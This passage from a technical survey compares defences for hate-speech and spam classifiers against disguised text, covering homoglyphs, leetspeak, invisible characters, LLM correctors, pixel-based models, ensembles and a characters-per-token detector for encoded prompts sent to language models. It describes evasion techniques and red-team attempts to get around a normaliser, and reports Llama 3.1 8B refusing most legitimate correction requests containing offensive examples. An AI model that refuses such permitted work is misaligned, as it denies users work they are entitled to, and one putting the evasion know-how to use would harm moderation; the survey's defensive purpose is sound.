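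1. Split the text at spaces and count the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are too many and the word doesn't look like a web address, remove them and rejoin the letters.
2. Look up unusual Unicode characters in prepared tables and replace them with keyboard characters.
3. Compare censored words such as "k\*\*l" with a list of toxic terms, and restore any that match.

The rules process about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server processor. Bitton and colleagues tested them on texts altered with AugLy, using five hate-speech detectors already trained on examples that people wrote to fool such detectors. The table shows the average of the five detectors' published scores, which was 74.1 on unaltered text.

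| Alteration | Without normaliser | With normaliser | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 | 101% |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 | 98% |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 | 97% |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 | 37% |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 | 13% |
| Leetspeak-style symbols | 53.9 | 54.2 | 2% |
| Split words | 57.2 | 57.5 | 2% |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0% |

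The normaliser worked very well, but only where it had a rule that fitted. It left "Th!s is @ugmented tex7" unchanged, so it wouldn't help with "1d10t" either. The scores near 100% probably reflect performance on a known table more than on a new one, because Bitton also co-wrote AugLy and may have had its substitutions in mind when preparing the tables.

A team of security specialists provided a better test of new schemes by writing 98 altered hateful texts. Many used typos and leetspeak, and others used repeated letters or emoji. For the second half of the session, the specialists had the normaliser's code and tried to get around it. The normaliser raised the detectors' average score on the 98 texts only from 39.5 to 41.3. This rise of 1.8 points doesn't support Bitton and colleagues' claim that the normaliser provides sufficient gains against attackers who adapt.

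It also helps to check whether the classifier needs a given rule. On a second task, judging whether one text follows from another, zero-width characters reduced RoBERTa's score from 62.1 to 35.5 but left BERT's at 53.8, presumably because BERT's tokeniser deletes them.

### Language models as correctors and rewriters

People keep adopting new homoglyphs, so a fixed table needs constant updating. Cooper and colleagues instead used language models to correct the text, in two ways. In the indirect method, a program replaces every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model fills in the blanks. The blanks don't show which characters were there, so an unfamiliar homoglyph is no harder to correct than a familiar one. In the direct method, the model receives the altered text and selects which characters to replace. Both prompts included a few worked examples.

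GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reached a similarity of 0.91 with the indirect method and 0.96 with the direct method on the 28,746 tweets. The next table shows the results of the harder test, on the 700 real tweets described earlier. Each F1 score is the average across the four hate-speech detectors without further training.

| Correction | Similarity to human correction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
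| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Unidecode | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Human | 1 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o-mini's direct corrections recovered about 95% of the lost F1. They also helped when the detectors had been trained on the dataset, raising the average from 0.83 to 0.92, compared with 0.93 for human corrections. So for homoglyphs, correcting the text worked better than training on it. But many of the characters were probably in GPT-4o-mini's pretraining data, so the direct method's score doesn't reliably show how well it would handle unseen ones.

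Unidecode, a standard software package, made the text more similar to the human version but barely helped the detectors. It converts other scripts to Latin letters largely by sound, but look-alikes need to be converted by appearance. Cyrillic р looks like p but sounds like r, so a disguised "pathetic" can come out as "rathetic".

Using language models to correct text creates other problems. Both models sometimes censored swear words while correcting them, which removes words the detector relies on. Llama 3.1 8B also refused some requests, particularly when the worked examples contained offensive language. With one set of examples, it refused 95% of requests. A corrector can also damage text that was fine, as Qwen2.5-7B did with the Uzbek scans.

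A rewriting model writes a new version of the whole message instead of only replacing characters, and the classifier reads that version. ATINTER, a 2023 rewriter trained only on word substitutions, also improved robustness to character-level attacks. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, because character edits were in effect a held-out family. One possible reason is that the rewriter learned to produce ordinary text and didn't need to recognise the particular attack, but its underlying language model may also have learned about misspellings in pretraining.

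The freedom to rewrite also makes errors harder to spot. If a rewriter turns "I will k1ll you" into "I will call you", the classifier receives a normal, harmless sentence. A tester should therefore read a sample of the rewritten messages and also measure both error rates on unaltered text.

### The cost to legitimate multilingual text

A table that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes turns the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into the English "cop". Deleting accents turns the Spanish "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"), which a toxicity classifier might flag. The indirect method is worse, because it replaces a Russian message with a row of blanks and has a language model invent the text.

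Correcting only words that mix scripts avoids most of this damage. "Idiоt" with a Cyrillic о contains both Latin and Cyrillic letters, while "сор" is entirely Cyrillic. But this rule could miss many spellings made up entirely of homoglyphs, which were 7% of the spellings in Cooper and colleagues' sample. The developer could also check the language of the surrounding message, although that is unreliable in short texts and for people who switch between languages.

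The scores above don't reflect these drawbacks. Bitton and colleagues tested only English, where their normaliser did not change performance on unaltered text, and Cooper and colleagues evaluated the recovery of disguised tweets. Before using a normaliser, an operator should test it on harmless messages in every language its users write, comparing the false positive rate in each language with and without the normaliser.

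### Giving the model the shapes

A character's identity number contains no information about its shape, so in 2019 Eger and colleagues used the 576 brightness values of each character's 24 × 24 picture as its input vector. The vectors for "i" and "ï" are therefore similar even if "ï" never appears in training.

They trained models with these visual vectors, with adversarial training, or with both, and tested them on VIPER's description-based look-alikes, most of which the models had not seen. They also tried a simple normaliser that replaces each unusual character with the ordinary one whose picture is most similar. It resembles a look-alike table that nobody has to write by hand.

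| Task | Result on description-based look-alikes |
|---|---|
| Pronunciation | Visual vectors helped a lot, while adversarial training alone didn't help |
| Part-of-speech tagging, half of characters altered | Adversarial training gained 12 points and the combination about 20, while visual vectors alone did slight harm |
| Toxic comments | The picture-based normaliser did better than the combination |

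The gains are in percentage points of the clean score. Shape information helped most on tasks where each letter mattered. In tagging, it helped only after the model had also trained on altered text, so the model had to learn to use the information.

The picture-based normaliser brought performance on the easy list almost back to the clean level, but it slightly lowered scores on unaltered English because it changed foreign words. The visual vectors handled size poorly, so the vector for a small raised "s" was not very similar to the one for an ordinary "s". Even with the combination, the score for dividing sentences into phrases was below 60% of its clean level when 90% of characters were altered.

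Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, removed the vocabulary. Their model, PIXEL, draws the text as a strip 16 pixels high and cuts it into square patches. In pretraining, it learned to reconstruct hidden patches of English text. For a particular task, the developer adds a classifier and trains the model further. Rust and colleagues compared PIXEL with BERT, which was trained on essentially the same data.

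| Attack or text | PIXEL | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging, look-alike characters | Above 92% | Down to 38% |
| Tagging, most other attacks in Zéroe | Little effect | Little effect |
| Inference between sentences, heavy noise | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
| Unaltered English, average of nine tasks | 74.1 | 80.0 |

The look-alikes came from Unicode's published list of confusable characters. The comparison doesn't test transfer, because the same attacks were used in training and testing. It does show a limit of augmentation, since BERT fell to 38% despite having trained on the same kind of look-alikes. BERT's tokeniser probably turned many of the altered words into "unknown" tokens, which discards information that training can't recover.

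It is unclear whether PIXEL is robust to look-alike characters it hasn't trained on. Rust and colleagues warn that its robustness may depend on the further training, and that it can perform poorly when the text appears in a different font. They could test transfer by holding out some of the look-alike characters and some fonts.

Neither visual method has a particular advantage against "eediot" or "idoit", which contain only ordinary letters. Drawing the text should make zero-width characters disappear, but that depends on the drawing software, and the attacks on PIXEL didn't include such characters. The lower score on unaltered English is also a drawback, although both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

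### Letting several classifiers vote

An ensemble asks several classifiers about each message. Salman and colleagues used three rules for combining the answers of k classifiers:

- Minority: flag the message if at least one classifier flags it.
- Majority: flag it if more than k/2 classifiers do.
- Consensus: flag it only if all k do.

With seven openly available spam detectors, the minority rule caught 83.4% of homoglyph spam, the majority rule 24.7% and consensus 7.9%. Most of the detectors missed most of the homoglyph messages, so most messages got past the majority rule, whereas an abuser has to fool every detector to get past the minority rule.

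However, the members made many of the same mistakes. Individually, they caught between 17.6% and 70.9% of the messages. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the seven would have caught about 98% of the messages, but the actual figure was 83.4%.

The drawback is that any one classifier can block a legitimate message. The next table shows this for the minority rule, with the fully trained BERT for comparison. The last column assumes that 5% of messages are spam and that none of the spam has been altered.

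| Filter | Homoglyph spam caught | FPR | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best three open models | 45.2% | 0.82% | 86% |
| Best five open models | 81.9% | 13.80% | 27% |
| All seven open models | 83.4% | 13.90% | 27% |
| fastText, LSTM and clean BERT | 83.4% | 2.86% | 65% |
| fastText, LSTM and two-attack BERT | 88.6% | 2.94% | 64% |
| BERT trained on all attacks | 99.5% | 0.82% | 86% |

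Going from three open models to five sharply raised both the detection rate and the FPR, but different models seem to have caused the two increases. If the ranking is by accuracy, the two additions were ngadou_bert, which flags 13.02% of legitimate messages by itself, and mrm8488_bert, which flags only 0.52% and catches 70.9% of homoglyph spam. The best three plus mrm8488_bert would have caught at least 70.9% of homoglyph spam, with an FPR of at most 1.34% (0.82 + 0.52). Choosing models by what each one adds to the ensemble is therefore better than adding them in order of accuracy.

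Even mrm8488_bert may be less useful than it looks. It caught 78.3% of unaltered spam but 89.0% of spam with inserted letters, which suggests that it labels text as spam partly because the text is odd. The false positive rates wouldn't show this because they were all measured on unaltered legitimate messages.

The ensemble in the fifth row is the most relevant to transfer, because none of its models had trained on homoglyphs. It closed 8.9 points of the 19.8-point gap between the two-attack BERT and the fully trained model. (The study's text gives the ensemble's score as 91.42%, which would close 11.7 points.) Nearly all the extra false positives come from the LSTM, whose own FPR is 2.90%. A single BERT with a lower threshold might also catch more homoglyph spam, so a fair comparison would set the ensemble and the single model to the same FPR.

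Salman and colleagues recommend majority or consensus voting for channels that carry bank codes. Those rules block fewer legitimate messages. With the seven open models, consensus voting has a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 0.22%, the lowest FPR of any single model. A majority needs at least three votes from models other than ngadou_bert, and the FPRs of those six add up to 2.52%, so the majority rule's FPR is at most a third of that, 0.84%. But a filter that catches only a quarter of homoglyph spam is a weak defence against it.

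### Detecting broken tokens

If nothing can read the disguised text reliably, an operator may still be able to detect that it is disguised. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. This ratio drops when a tokeniser breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces. In the paper's example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

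They collected about 20,000 English prompts and altered each in five ways: leetspeak, reversed text, a Caesar cipher, binary and Base64. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser. It separated leetspeak prompts from ordinary ones with 99.4% to 99.8% accuracy.

Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold using all five kinds of altered text, so their result isn't held-out. A single threshold can't overfit much, and the method would probably do well on other schemes that disguise a whole prompt. A stricter evaluation would set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary text alone, then test each scheme separately.

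Abusers often disguise only one word. "Everyone at school thinks you are a pathetic 1d10t" has 50 characters and would take about 13 tokens, or 3.8 characters per token, well above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest measuring short stretches of text, such as five tokens. That could catch "1d10t", but it could also flag phone numbers, prices and order codes, so its FPR needs to be measured separately. Misspellings such as "idoit" split into only two or three tokens and would be hard to catch either way.

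Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token. To avoid flagging them, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokeniser from GPT-2, an older, mainly English model. This tokeniser often splits one Chinese character into several meaningless pieces, a pattern that identifies the text as non-Latin. They don't cover obfuscated Chinese and Arabic, and they didn't test homoglyphs or invisible characters.

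The method detects obfuscation, not harm, so blocking everything it flags would reproduce the odd-character rule from the previous section. Sending flagged messages to a corrector or moderator makes more sense.

### Matching the defence to the failed test

Several of these defences work well together. Bitton and colleagues recommend normalisation for character-level changes and retraining for changes of wording. An operator can also normalise a message before passing it to an augmented classifier. The table gives a starting point.

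| Failed test | Defence to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative fonts or added accents | NFKC for fonts, and deleting accents where the language allows it | Names and words that need their accents |
| Invisible characters | Delete them before tokenisation | Persian text and emoji that use them |
| New homoglyphs | Correction by a language model, or visual input | Characters missing from any table, and legitimate text in other scripts |
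| New leetspeak table | More substitute characters in training, then a learned corrector | A further table, and harmless codes and numbers |
| Trained characters in new words | Augmentation that covers more words | Words that appeared only in plain spelling |
| Phonetic spellings, swaps or deletions | Augmentation with that mechanism, or a rewriting model | Whether rewriting changes the meaning |
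| Mixed schemes | Normalise first, then train on the combinations that remain | A pair of schemes that never occurred together in training |
| Typos near the end of a prompt, with a probe on a language model | The fixed suffix | Unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Repeated attempts by an attacker | An ensemble under the minority rule | A new search against the whole ensemble, at a fixed FPR |
| Entirely encoded prompts | Characters per token | Ordinary text in every language the service supports |
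| Too many flags on harmless obfuscated text | Augmentation of both classes, or normalisation | Both error rates for each scheme |
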